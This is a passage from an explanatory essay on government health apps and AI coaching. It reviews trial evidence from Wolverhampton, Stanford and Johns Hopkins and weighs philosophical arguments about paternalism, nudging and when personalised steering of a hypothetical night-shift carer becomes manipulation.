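England's largest test of a government lifestyle app was a trial of financial incentives. The app, Better Health: Rewards, set personalised goals such as walking more or eating more fruit, and users could take on two a week for 20 weeks. Everyone got the app, a free fitness tracker if they needed one, and points for meeting their goals, but the cash value of the points varied between groups. The Behavioural Insights Team evaluated the trial, and Tagliaferri, Brown and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Evaluation of a financial incentives scheme*.

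About 28,000 adults registered, and the 12,767 who completed baseline measurements entered the trial. The evaluators assigned everyone in a household to the same group so that participants would not discover that someone they lived with was being offered more for the same steps.

| Group | People | Most they could earn from goals | No usable exercise data at five months | Extra steps a day (wider analysis) | Extra fruit and vegetables a day |
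|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7,791 | £0 | 72% | n/a | n/a |
| Low reward | 1,900 | £26.15 | 65% | 106 | 16 g |
| Medium reward | 1,532 | £130.75 | 63% | 736 | 18 g |
| High reward | 1,544 | £183.05 | 61% | −4 | 29 g |

In the analysis they had specified in advance, the evaluators pooled the three reward groups and compared them with the control group at five months. The reward groups averaged 42 more steps a day (95 per cent confidence interval 170 fewer to 254 more) and 1.1 more minutes of moderate to vigorous exercise. Neither difference was statistically significant. The interval for steps includes both a small decrease and an increase three times the size of Singapore's.

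That analysis left out days when someone wore the tracker for under six hours. The evaluators came to think this rule was discarding a lot of good data, and a second analysis without it included about 40 per cent more people. In the second analysis, the rewards added 256 steps and 1.9 minutes a day, both statistically significant. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2025), the evaluators agreed the change before anyone could see the five-month data, so it is unlikely that they made it to get a better result.

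The extra steps are still hard to interpret. Nearly all of them came from the medium group, while the people who could earn the most walked no more than those who could earn nothing. Tagliaferri and colleagues found the same pattern in their original analysis and thought it was probably due to chance. The result for exercise is more convincing, because all three reward groups gained about two minutes. However, the increase was as large for £26 as for £183, so either a small payment is enough or something other than the money caused it.

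In the official summary, *Better Health* (2025), officials at the Department of Health and Social Care emphasised the better result, writing that the incentives had a "small but statistically significant impact" on physical activity. Tagliaferri and colleagues report in their abstract that the incentives had no statistically significant effect, and mention the wider analysis afterwards. Both statements are defensible, but a minister who read only the summary would get a more favourable impression of the incentives.

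Dropout adds more uncertainty. By the fifth month, 72 per cent of the control group provided no usable exercise data, compared with 63 per cent of the paid groups. The evaluators corrected for this by giving more weight to people who stayed but resembled those who had left. The correction can account for age or baseline fitness, but not for unmeasured motivation. People who kept uploading data without being paid for their steps were probably more motivated than those who were paid, so the trial may have underestimated the rewards' effect.

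The effect on diet was clearer. The paid groups reported eating 187 grams of fruit and vegetables a day, compared with 166 in the control group, a gain of about a quarter of a portion. They also ate 0.35 grams more fibre. Intake of sugar and saturated fat did not change significantly across the paid groups as a whole.

These figures come from people's own, incomplete accounts of what they had eaten. The control group reported eating an average of 1,204 calories a day, but the evaluators estimated that its members burned 1,838. With an average weight of 81 kilograms, they were almost certainly eating more than they reported. If being paid to eat vegetables made people more likely to remember eating them, some of the 21 grams may reflect better reporting.

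Weight did not change significantly. The paid groups were 0.26 kilograms lighter, with a confidence interval from 0.76 lighter to 0.24 heavier. The scheme didn't pay anyone to lose weight, and five months is a short time, so this doesn't prove that it failed. But the evidence for better health is weaker than the evidence for changed habits.

City of Wolverhampton Council announced that residents had taken nearly 8 billion steps in the pilot, but that total includes all the walking they would have done anyway. Even if the payments led all 4,976 people in the reward groups to walk an extra 256 steps a day, the higher estimate, for the full 20 weeks, they would account for about 178 million steps, or 2 per cent of the total.

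The control group had the same app, so the trial cannot show whether the app itself helped. It may have, as some participants told interviewers that having a tracker motivated them, but testing this would have required a group with neither app nor tracker. The result is therefore little evidence for or against England's planned AI Health Coach.

### What the AI adds

The Singapore trial doesn't isolate the AI's effect either. It compared people who got personalised messages with people who didn't, so a staff member choosing from the same 96 templates at random might have done just as well. To find out what AI contributes, researchers need to hold the rest of the programme constant.

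*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested an exercise app with a chatbot coach called Beebo. The study gave 54 people either the full app or a version that had no language model but kept the goals, weekly plans, reminders and a garden that grew as the user made progress. After four weeks, twice as many participants as before were meeting the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week, but those with the AI coach were no more active than the others.

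The coach did change how people thought about exercise. Its users enjoyed exercise more, believed more strongly that it was doing them good, and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Jörke and colleagues reasonably suggest that these attitudes may help people keep exercising for longer, but a four-week study can't test that.

The study had 54 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the researchers designed it to explore how people used the coach rather than to prove that it worked. James Landay, the senior author, said in Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset* that the comparison app was deliberately hard to beat, since it had features that most commercial apps lack. That makes it a good test for a government, because goals and reminders are cheap and predictable, and a health ministry should want to know what a chatbot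 adds to them.

People with the AI coach spent more than five times as long in the app as people without it, but they did no more exercise. A ministry that judged its coach by usage would have wrongly concluded that it was a great success.

The best evidence in favour of AI comes from a trial reported in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers referred 368 overweight American adults with prediabetes, meaning raised blood sugar that is not yet diabetes, to one of two year-long programmes. One was an app called Sweetch, which came with a digital scale and used reinforcement learning to adapt its notifications to each user. In the other, human coaches taught groups remotely.

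Participants succeeded if they lost 5 per cent of their weight, lost 4 per cent and exercised for 150 minutes a week, or lowered their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, by 0.2 percentage points. In the AI group, 31.7 per cent succeeded, compared with 31.9 per cent in the human-led group. A larger share of people also started the AI programme (93.4 per cent against 82.7), and Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) reports that a larger share completed it (63.9 per cent against 50.3).

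This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is not much worse than the existing one. The researchers decided beforehand that "not much worse" meant within 15 percentage points. That margin is generous, since a programme 15 points behind would have had little more than half as many successes. The result was better than required, as the data make it unlikely that the AI was more than about 8 points worse.

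The Sweetch trial had no group without a programme, so it can't show how many people would have succeeded anyway. The review *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes an older trial, Alive-PD, in which people with prediabetes received either an automated programme of emails and weekly goals or their usual care. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by 0.26 points with the programme and by 0.18 with usual care. The fall with usual care was close to the 0.2 points that counted as success in the Sweetch trial, so some of the successes in both Sweetch groups were probably not due to either programme.

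Participants in Alive-PD also lost more weight than the usual-care group. The programme was automated, but it used fixed algorithms and tailored emails rather than a language model.

Even in the Sweetch trial, it isn't clear that the AI was responsible. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, asked participants which features had helped them reach their goals. Half of those who answered said the digital scale had, and 47 per cent said weight tracking had. Only 29 per cent said the same of the notifications, which were the main AI feature, and slightly more than that disagreed. People aren't always good judges of what influences them, but these answers suggest that much of the effect came from the scale and weight tracking.

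There is little other evidence. A 2026 review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, found 11 studies, and only the Sweetch trial randomised its participants. For now, the evidence supports using AI when the health service can't afford a human coach or people can't find time to see one. It doesn't show that adding AI to a decent app makes people healthier.

### Who gains and who drops out

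Most people who sign up for these programmes don't stick with them. Ang, Tan and colleagues assume in their cost model that 38.5 per cent of participants keep taking part, because that was the share still uploading data at the end of the National Steps Challenge's third season. In a similar scheme in Seoul, 55.5 per cent of the 50,145 people who registered reached 7,000 steps on fewer than three days a week in the first month, according to *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives*.

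The decline was faster in Thailand's first national steps challenge. *Daily Step Counts from the First Thailand National Steps Challenge in 2020* reports that average daily steps fell from 3,196 in the first period to 1,205 in the fifth. The researchers recommend counting the whole day's steps in future, so these averages probably understate how much people walked, but the drop is still steep.

The people who stay in these programmes are often those with less to gain from them. In Wolverhampton, 31 per cent of participants did more than 30 minutes of moderate to vigorous exercise a week at the start, but the share was 41 per cent among those still providing exercise data at five months. Men, younger people and people from deprived areas were more likely to drop out. Women made up 67 per cent of participants from the outset, and participants averaged 7,438 steps a day before the trial began,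 about 2,000 more than the British average the evaluators cite.

The people who used the Sweetch app least were heavier as well, with a median body mass index of 33.5, compared with 30.8 among those who used it most. They also tended to be younger, with a median age of 52 against 65, which suggests that older people can manage health apps. In Singapore's steps challenge, too, the oldest participants increased their steps the most.

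Among those who stay, the rewards seem to help some less active people. In Wolverhampton's original analysis, they added 2.1 minutes of exercise a day for people who had been inactive and nothing measurable for those who hadn't. People from the most deprived areas gained 1.7 minutes and everyone else 0.7, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. But people from less deprived areas increased their fruit and vegetable intake the most, by 25 grams a day. This may be partly because fresh fruit costs money, while walking is free.

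The evaluators did not adjust these subgroup results for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences could be due to chance. They still recommend limiting future schemes to people in more deprived groups. That would direct the money to the people whose exercise increased most, but not to those whose diets improved most.

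## May a state steer adults for their own good?

Farah, a hypothetical carer in a nursing home, works 12-hour nights and sleeps from ten in the morning until about four. Her government's health app gives her a target of 10,000 steps a day, and at one in the afternoon it reminds her that she is 6,000 short. Walking 6,000 steps takes about an hour. Farah would like to be fitter, but when she has a spare hour she would rather sleep.

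A state may tell Farah that exercise is good for her, and even strict defenders of liberty accept this. Deciding for her that exercise should come before sleep is harder to justify.

### Mill's limit

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that each person is "the proper guardian of his own health" and that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. This limit, which philosophers call the harm principle, rules out compelling people for their own good, whether through the law or through what Mill called "the moral coercion of public opinion".

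Mill thought people should encourage one another to choose well, and could even press advice on someone who hadn't asked for it, as long as that person made the final decision. By that standard, a ministry may write to Farah about the benefits of walking. Telling her that nine in ten people walk more than she does is closer to what he opposed, because he feared social pressure as well as the law. But the message is private, so it is far from the public disapproval that a leaderboard on the staffroom wall might bring.

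Exercise and diet are hard cases for Mill because the harm to others is real but thinly spread. He accepted that people who damage their health can hurt their families and use up a community's resources. He thought society could step in when there was "definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to someone else or to the public. He therefore thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, but that nobody should be punished just for being drunk.

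Inactivity rarely meets that test. Missing one walk harms no one, and any illness may be decades away. Mill thought society should put up with such uncertain harms for the sake of freedom, though he wrote long before governments in countries such as Britain paid for most people's health care. In Farah's case, the most definite risk to others is tiredness, since an exhausted carer may give a resident the wrong tablets. The harm principle therefore gives the state a better reason to protect her sleep than to get her to walk more.

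The principle is also less helpful when people have conflicting wishes. It forbids compelling adults against their will, but many inactive people want to be more active. Zee told GovInsider that Singaporeans already know how to live healthily, and that the challenge is helping them do it. If someone means to go for a walk but keeps forgetting, a reminder helps them do what they already want to do.

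### The argument for nudging

Thaler and Sunstein's libertarian paternalism builds on that possibility. Their argument has four premises:

1. People make predictable mistakes about their own interests.
2. Some choice architecture is unavoidable, so something will steer people anyway.
3. Steering is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves".
4. People must keep all their options and be able to ignore the nudge at little cost.

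If all four hold, a state that nudges people towards better health takes nothing from them and helps them get something they want.

There is good evidence that people make predictable mistakes. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* lists inertia, unrealistic optimism, limited attention and present bias, which means giving the present too much weight relative to the future. But this evidence is about people in general, and the app sends its message to a particular person. Farah's low step count might reflect present bias or a sensible decision to rest. Sunstein's own paper on AI and paternalism, *Brave New World?* (2024), warns in a discussion of car buyers that regulators must demonstrate present bias, not just assert it.

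The claim that steering is unavoidable fits a canteen, which has to arrange its food somehow, but not a push notification, which nobody has to send. According to Koralus, Sunstein defends the claim by questioning whether acting really differs from failing to act. If it doesn't, silence is a nudge too. Koralus replies that any government that isn't totalitarian has to draw this distinction, because a liberal state must leave many things alone. This seems right, because otherwise a ministry would need no more justification for waking someone with a notification than for letting them sleep.

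A weaker version of the argument that nudging is unavoidable applies once the app exists. If the home screen shows a step goal, the goal has to start at some number, unless the app leaves it blank or asks the user to choose. Being asked about every choice in life would be a serious burden, but one question at sign-up takes little attention and would let Farah enter 5,000 or skip the goal altogether.

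Sunstein defends nudges partly because some are unavoidable, but he also thinks optional ones are often an excellent idea because they make people's lives easier. For messages like Farah's, this second argument depends on whether they serve her own goals and how easily she can ignore them.

The target fails by Farah's own judgement. Thaler and Sunstein could accept this without giving up their theory, since they defend only nudges that pass the test. But a ministry sending the same target to a million people can't easily tell which of them it suits. The timing of the judgement also matters. If six months of messages taught Farah to care about her step count, the ministry could cite her new attitude as proof that she had wanted the messages all along. A fairer test is what she thought before the messages started, or what she would think if she knew how they were meant to influence her.

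The message burdens her even if she ignores it, because it wakes her at one in the afternoon, before she has any chance to swipe it away. Being told to change can also be unpleasant in itself. Sunstein cites a large study of graphic warning labels on sugary drinks in which the average participant would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. And where meeting a step target earns a discount on health insurance, as in Singapore's pilot, someone who ignores the target gives up the discount.

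### What officials would have to know

*The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2009) compares nudging with central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. In a 2010 summary of the paper, Whitman accepts that officials could improve people's lives if they knew everyone's true preferences, their biases, and the situations in which those biases appear. Without that knowledge, he argues, officials may well make people's decisions worse.

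Mill had similarly written that the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. The later *Knowledge Problems in Paternalist Policymaking* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2019) emphasises local and tacit knowledge, which people pick up from experience and may struggle to put into words. Suppose Farah's employer makes her leave her fitness tracker in a locker. She may walk 8,000 steps a night between residents' rooms, and the app records none of them. She knows this without thinking about it, but the ministry concludes that she is inactive and needs encouragement.

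One reply is that officials only have to judge better than the people they advise. *Expert Paternalism*, an article in the Florida Law Review, defends the view that experts make better decisions than laypeople even when both have similar biases. The view is convincing on medical facts, such as how inactivity affects the risk of diabetes. But an expert on exercise has no special knowledge of how much an hour's sleep should matter to Farah.

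A better reply to the knowledge objection is that a nudge requires less knowledge than a ban. If a doctor's advice doesn't fit, the patient can ignore it, and nobody concludes that doctors should stop giving advice. The objection therefore gets stronger as the pressure increases, with little force against a leaflet and more against a daily target with money attached. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, reply to Sunstein that the debate has to move beyond generalisations and get "into the weeds". For a step target, the details include when it arrives, what the tracker misses and what happens to people who ignore it.

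The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raise a deeper problem in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). Libertarian paternalism assumes that removing a person's errors would reveal what they really want. Infante and colleagues compare this to imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent or to expect it to have consistent preferences.

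After a night shift, Farah says she wants sleep above everything. On a day off, soon after a worrying check-up, she says getting fit comes first. She may be well informed and thinking clearly both times. If so, correcting her errors won't reveal which answer is the real one, and there may be no "real" preference for the ministry to discover.

This objection is strong when someone's goals conflict, but many cases are simpler. If Farah plans a walk for Sunday, forgets, and is annoyed with herself on Monday, it is clear what she wanted. A reminder she had asked for would help, and justifying it would not require a theory of her inner rational self.

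The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has a different worry, which would remain even if officials were always right. He asked, in a 2014 review of Sunstein's work in the *New York Review of Books*, what happens to people's self-respect when someone else arranges their choices for their own good. On this view, nudging treats citizens as poor choosers who need managing. Farah spends her nights making decisions that keep frail people safe, so she might reasonably resent an app that assumes she can't decide when to go for a walk.

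Sunstein compares good nudges to a GPS device, which helps drivers get where they want to go without insulting them. He also points out that people sometimes prefer not to choose, and that respecting this preference isn't paternalistic. Both points are fair, but a driver chooses the destination before the GPS device gives directions. If Farah had asked the app to set her a target, Waldron's objection would have little force. A target she didn't ask for is more like a GPS device that also picks the destination.

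### Could AI ask her instead?

AI might solve some of these problems by treating each person differently. Sunstein proposes "choice engines", which ask people about themselves and their preferences and then recommend what to choose. A choice engine for cars might ask about budget, size and fuel economy and offer a good, a better and a best option, but people could still buy any car they liked.

He starts from the problem that a policy can have a good average effect without making people better off overall. Calorie labels, for example, seem to influence people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. The labels may leave the second group eating as before but feeling ashamed.

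The same could happen with step counts. Suppose an app messages 100 people, and eighty who are already fairly active each add 100 steps a day, while the other twenty add none and feel bad about it. The average rises by 80 steps, about as much as in the Singapore trial, but the people who most needed help are worse off. It is reassuring that a less active group in that trial gained more than everyone else, though step counts can't show who was glad to get the messages.

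A choice engine could do much better for Farah than a standard target. She could tell it that she works nights, that her tracker stays in a locker, and that sleep comes first. It might then suggest a ten-minute walk before work and a longer one on her days off, and send nothing before four in the afternoon. In the abstract of *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein presents such tools as a way to respect Mill and Hayek's case for free choice, which rested partly on what individuals know. He argues that personalised tools could help people deal with missing information and biases while leaving the decision to them.

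This answers a good part of the knowledge objection. Farah's shifts, her unrecorded steps and her sleep are facts that she can supply and software can use. How much weight to give sleep and exercise is another matter. Suppose the choice engine scores each possible day like this:

score = (a × hours of sleep) + (b × hours of walking)

Here a is how much an hour of sleep matters and b is how much an hour of walking matters. Farah can sleep six hours and not walk, or sleep five hours and walk for one.

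| | Six hours' sleep, no walk | Five hours' sleep, one-hour walk |
|---|---|---|
| Farah's weights (a = 3, b = 2) | 18 | 17 |
| A ministry's weights (a = 2, b = 3) | 12 | 13 |

The data about Farah is the same in both rows, but the advice is different. When the walk means an hour less sleep, the software will recommend it only if b is larger than a. A more accurate tracker wouldn't help decide whether it should be. If the only aim were to live as long as possible, medical research could in principle supply the weights, but somebody would still have to choose that aim, and Farah may not share it.

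One solution is to let Farah set the weights. Sunstein's proposal allows for this, since choice engines can ask people what they care about, but he also wants the engines to correct for bias. He suggests, for instance, that an AI could decide how much information to show people by predicting what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. Someone then has to decide what counts as a bias. When Farah says she would rather sleep than walk, the software can treat that as a preference and plan around it, or treat it as present bias and keep encouraging her to walk.

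Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that whoever builds the choice engine defines the ideal chooser, so people who think they are getting closer to what they really want may only be getting closer to the designer's model of them. This is a serious problem for choices where people's goals conflict. Personalisation reduces what officials need to find out about Farah's life, but if the engine overrides her stated priorities, whoever sets the target still makes the hardest judgement.

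The Cosmos Institute essay also argues that people learn to judge well by making choices, as Mill believed, and that they will lose the ability if software chooses for them. Its evidence includes a study in which school students using ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice work but 17 per cent lower on exams taken without it. The study is weak evidence about exercise habits, and people can rely on reminders to go for a walk without harming their character. But deciding how much sleep to give up for fitness is a judgement about how to live. A choice engine that showed Farah both plans and explained the trade-off would leave that judgement to her.

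Governments' tools so far fall short of this ideal. NudgeRank ranks messages by likely response and takes no account of Farah's goals. Health Plan AI comes closer, because it starts from goals that users have discussed with a doctor. Sunstein warns that a choice engine could also be crude, biased or built to serve its designer, and he calls for legal safeguards. He is mainly concerned with sellers, but a ministry has interests too, such as reporting a large rise in the nation's step count.

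### When a ban might be better

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks nudges don't go far enough. As Sunstein summarises her view, if we know that people's mistakes seriously harm them, it is odd to insist that they be free to keep making them. She would judge paternalistic laws by their costs and benefits, and she doesn't think free choice is reason enough to reject a law whose benefits exceed its costs. Others who share her view add that many nudges achieve little, and a gain of 82 steps a day doesn't weaken that complaint.

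Her argument works well for some foods. Trans fats, for example, cause health problems, and hardly anyone chooses a biscuit because it contains them. Banning them takes very little away from people who eat biscuits, and it protects people who would never open a health app. Unlike a notification, a ban also has to win a public vote. Sunstein accepts that a mandate or ban may be justified where the evidence is very strong, and gives trans fats and seatbelts as possible examples.

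Bans work badly for exercise because there is no harmful ingredient to remove. To make Farah walk 10,000 steps, the state would have to monitor and penalise her, and she would lose sleep. That policy would almost certainly fail Conly's own test. Sunstein points out that bans can also do more harm than good when people differ a lot, because a ban may take away something that some people value highly to spare others a small loss. And a cost-benefit test needs weights for sleep, pleasure and health, just as a choice engine does.

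Some defenders of prevention avoid paternalism by appealing to public costs. If Farah develops diabetes, taxpayers or other insured people will pay for much of her treatment, so her habits are partly their business. Mill responded to a version of this argument by saying that if society was going to punish adults for neglecting themselves, he would rather it did so openly for their own sake than on the pretence that they owed society their good health.

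The argument that inactive people impose health costs on others is stronger now that so many people share the cost of health care, and it gives a government a good reason to fund exercise classes and health advice. But it depends on the programme saving money, and the savings projected for Singapore's step challenge assumed activity gains that were probably too high. Someone who lives longer may also draw a pension and need care for longer. The argument also applies to skiers and motorcyclists, who cost the health service money too.

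If the message is meant to save public money, the ministry can't defend it as serving Farah's own goals. The ministry should tell her that it would like her to walk more because illness is expensive, and let her decide how much that matters to her.

### Her habits or her rota

Farah's main obstacle to exercise may be her working hours, which no notification can change. After years of working on nudges, the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2023) now argue in *The i-frame and the s-frame* that their field has focused too much on individuals (the "i-frame") and too little on the rules and institutions people live under (the "s-frame").

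Obesity is one of Chater and Loewenstein's main examples. Researchers have often blamed it on present bias, but Chater and Loewenstein know of no evidence that present bias has changed over time or differs between countries in ways that would explain the differences in obesity. People who migrate often take on the obesity patterns of the place they move to. This suggests that changing the food supply would achieve more than improving everyone's willpower. Self-control still matters, because, as Chater and Loewenstein say, a weakness that did little harm when food was scarce can do a lot when companies design products to exploit it.

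Chater and Loewenstein also claim, more controversially, that nudges get in the way of stronger policies. They argue that food and oil companies like to present problems as matters of personal responsibility because this takes attention away from taxes and regulation. BP, for example, promoted the personal "carbon footprint" in the early 2000s with an online calculator. Chater and Loewenstein think behavioural scientists have unwittingly helped such companies by offering governments a cheap and uncontroversial alternative.

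The best direct evidence comes from surveys about climate policy that Loewenstein ran with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. According to the food-policy platform TABLE, 70 per cent of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option, but only 55 per cent did when a green-energy nudge was also available. In a repeat survey, support was 72 per cent without the nudge and 63 per cent with it. When the researchers described the tax as painful, support was 46 per cent without the nudge and 38 per cent with it, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

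Sunstein replies in *The real world of policymaking* that these surveys show nothing about how governments make laws. He worked on more than 2,000 regulations in the US government and knows of no case in which a nudge stopped a stronger measure. He thinks nudges are more likely to draw attention to a problem and build support for regulation. He also points out that governments have used research on present bias to justify taxes on cigarettes and sugary drinks, so behavioural science has often supported system-wide change.

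Sunstein is right that a survey about energy can't show that step-count messages prevent laws on food or working hours. His own experience isn't decisive either, because an official sees the proposals that reach the government but may never hear about the ones nobody bothered to make. Chater and Loewenstein have shown that displacement can happen in public opinion, but not that it has happened in health policy.

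If the risk is real, it may be fairly easy to reduce. In Bittel's *Why Climate Change and the Obesity Epidemic Are Not Your Fault*, an interview about the book Chater and Loewenstein later wrote, Loewenstein says that nudges didn't reduce support for stronger policies when people were clearly told how little the nudges achieved. A health ministry could therefore publish the effect per person. CueZen's 44 billion extra steps sound far more impressive than the same result expressed as fewer than 100 extra steps per person per day.

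The demand for evidence can also favour nudges. Singapore could compare people who got messages with people who didn't, but a government can rarely give half its citizens a different food system or labour law. Officials who fund only what they can test in a randomised trial will therefore fund a lot of messages. Chater and Loewenstein accept that system-wide policies often fail too, and suggest judging such policies by comparing countries and periods.

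For Farah, the system-wide alternative might be a rule guaranteeing longer rests between night shifts. It could give her time for both sleep and a walk, and officials wouldn't need to know which she valued more. They would need to find out, for example, whether nursing homes could recruit enough staff and whether some carers prefer long shifts because they mean fewer journeys to work. The rule would also cost far more than a notification. But if the government pays for Farah's nursing home as well as her health app, it could improve her rota, and the lower cost of a notification is a weak reason to wake her at one in the afternoon instead.

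## When does personalised steering become manipulation?

Suppose Farah has a day off and has slept properly. A walk would now suit her, but there are still ways of getting her to take one that she would resent if she found out about them. Her app might send any of these messages:

- A reminder: "You planned a walk for 5 pm."
- A true social comparison: "9 in 10 active participants average 5,000 steps a day."
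- A loss-framed prompt: "Don't lose your six-day streak. Walk today."
- A message timed to a low mood: "A short walk might help." The software has inferred from her sleep and her curt replies that she is feeling low, and it has learned that she does what it suggests on such days.

The comparison resembles one that Singapore has sent. The mood message is hypothetical, because Chiam and colleagues don't describe NudgeRank as inferring anyone's mood.

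All four messages leave Farah free to stay at home, so they count as nudges. Whether they manipulate her depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It finds no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

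### Three accounts, four messages

In a 2010 paper that *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch contrast rational persuasion, which offers facts and valid arguments, with "shaping" people's choices by exploiting flaws in their judgement. They think shaping reduces people's control over their own deliberation and can be worse than open force. A driver who hates seat belts but wears one to avoid a fine has at least made a choice, unlike someone who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal message on television.

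Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether it is hidden. People can weigh an influence alongside other considerations only if they know about it. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and they do it better when they can target a particular person. But on this account a hidden influence can be manipulative without targeting anyone in particular.

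Nys and Engelen (2017), in *Judging Nudging*, defend nudging people towards better health. They argue that many nudges aren't manipulative, that some manipulative ones are justified because they preserve people's autonomy, and that even a nudge that violates some people's autonomy can be legitimate if it results from a genuinely democratic process.

None of these writers discusses Farah's messages, but their accounts suggest the following answers.

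| Message | Does it persuade or shape? | Is the influence hidden? | Could it be justified anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Neither; it helps her carry out her own plan | No | No special justification needed |
| True comparison | Persuades if it informs her, shapes if it shames her | Partly, if she can't tell who is in the comparison | Yes, if it serves a goal she has |
| Loss-framed prompt | Shapes | Not if she recognises the pressure | Yes, if she wants to keep the habit |
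| Low-mood message | Shapes | Yes | Only with difficulty, unless she asked for it |

The reminder is easy to defend because Farah made the plan. *Taking Paternalism Out of Nudge*, a 2016 paper about patients who don't take their medicine, similarly treats timely reminders as non-paternalistic because, unlike defaults or nudges that exploit loss aversion (the tendency to mind a loss more than an equal gain), they don't require officials to decide what is best for the patient.

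Sending the reminder every ten minutes would be nagging, which many people call manipulative even though nothing about it is hidden. This is a problem for Susser and colleagues. They argue that in similar cases, such as blatant guilt trips, a person who knows what is going on either can't resist, and so is being coerced, or can resist and has merely acted for a bad reason. That seems too neat, because an app that nags Farah into a walk hasn't coerced her, yet she can complain of more than having acted for a bad reason. Their account identifies concealment better than it identifies pressure.

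The social comparison is harder to judge. Minnesota once told its residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes. Susser and colleagues call this true message "plausibly manipulative" because its purpose may have been hidden. The purpose of a step count in a health app is obvious, but Farah can't see how the app chose the people it compares her with. The "active participants" group leaves out the people who walk least, so she looks further behind than she would in a comparison with her neighbours.

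She may also not realise how much the comparison affects her. In a Californian experiment published in 2008, Jessica Nolan and colleagues hung messages on people's doors asking them to save energy. The message that most neighbours were already doing so cut electricity use the most, yet people rated their neighbours' behaviour as their least important reason for saving energy. If being aware of an influence means knowing how strong it is, almost every social comparison is partly hidden from the people it influences.

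It would be too strict to call a nudge manipulative whenever the government doesn't explain how it works. Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because people understand roughly why the pictures are there and what they are meant to do. It would be different if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers. By this test, a message that compares its reader with a clearly defined group is acceptable, but it is doubtful if the group was chosen to make the reader look bad.

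The app could have stated the same fact about the streak as a gain, such as "Walk today and make it seven." Defenders of nudging might again reply that some wording is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a packed subway train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

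Hausman and Welch would object to the streak message, since they name loss aversion as a weakness that people exploit. Susser and colleagues would probably be more lenient, because most adults know what a streak is for. But they criticise Uber for using drivers' attachment to goals to keep them driving, by telling those who were about to stop work "you're $10 away from making $330!" NudgeRank has a template for telling people that they are "getting pretty close" to 10,000 steps, which appeals to the same attachment.

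Uber profits when a driver keeps working, while Singapore's Health Promotion Board wants people to be healthier. But steering can be manipulative even when the motive is good. Susser and colleagues imagine friends who know you want to drink less and secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol. They have manipulated you, even though you make a better decision. The streak is also a problem because the app created the thing Farah is afraid of losing. A warning that she will lose fitness if she stops exercising at least refers to something that matters outside the app.

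Loss framing may also have very little effect. Koralus points out that systematic framing effects are hard to find, and that experience weakens some of the best-known ones. If the message doesn't affect Farah, then on Susser and colleagues' view nobody has manipulated her, because "manipulated" implies that the attempt succeeded. They therefore also judge "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate someone, so a ministry couldn't defend a dishonest message by showing that it failed.

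The low-mood message uses the worst method, though its wording is the most innocent. Susser and colleagues' clearest example of a manipulative practice comes from a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied that it offered tools for targeting advertisements at those moments. Selling things to unhappy teenagers is much worse than suggesting a walk to an adult, and the walk may do Farah good. But she doesn't know why the message came when it did, and it came when she was least likely to question it.

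Timing a message to a weak moment isn't always wrong. Chiam and colleagues cite an app for people recovering from alcoholism that alerts them when their phone's location shows they are near a place where they are likely to drink. The alert reaches them when they are vulnerable, but it protects a decision they have already made. If Farah had ticked a box saying "message me when I seem low", her message would also have protected a decision she had already made.

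### A nudge that keeps adjusting

The low-mood message needs software that tracks Farah's behaviour and adapts to it. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this a hypernudge. Her paper *‘Hypernudge’* (2017) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route that the driver is free to ignore, and each time the driver does, it works out another from the car's new position and the live traffic.

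Yeung describes feedback in three directions. A system adjusts what each person sees in response to what they do. It sends data back to its operator, who can store it and use it for other purposes. It also adjusts to trends across the whole population. Singapore's system does all three, but it is much slower than Google Maps and more limited in what it can send.

| Feature | Singapore's NudgeRank |
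|---|---|
| Adjusts to each person | Yes; someone who goes to the gym can get "Good job, keep it up!" the next day |
| Sends data back to the operator | Yes; opens, ratings and activity |
| Learns from the whole population | Yes; it uses what similar people opened |
| Adjusts from moment to moment | No; it retrains once a day, which takes 90 to 150 minutes |
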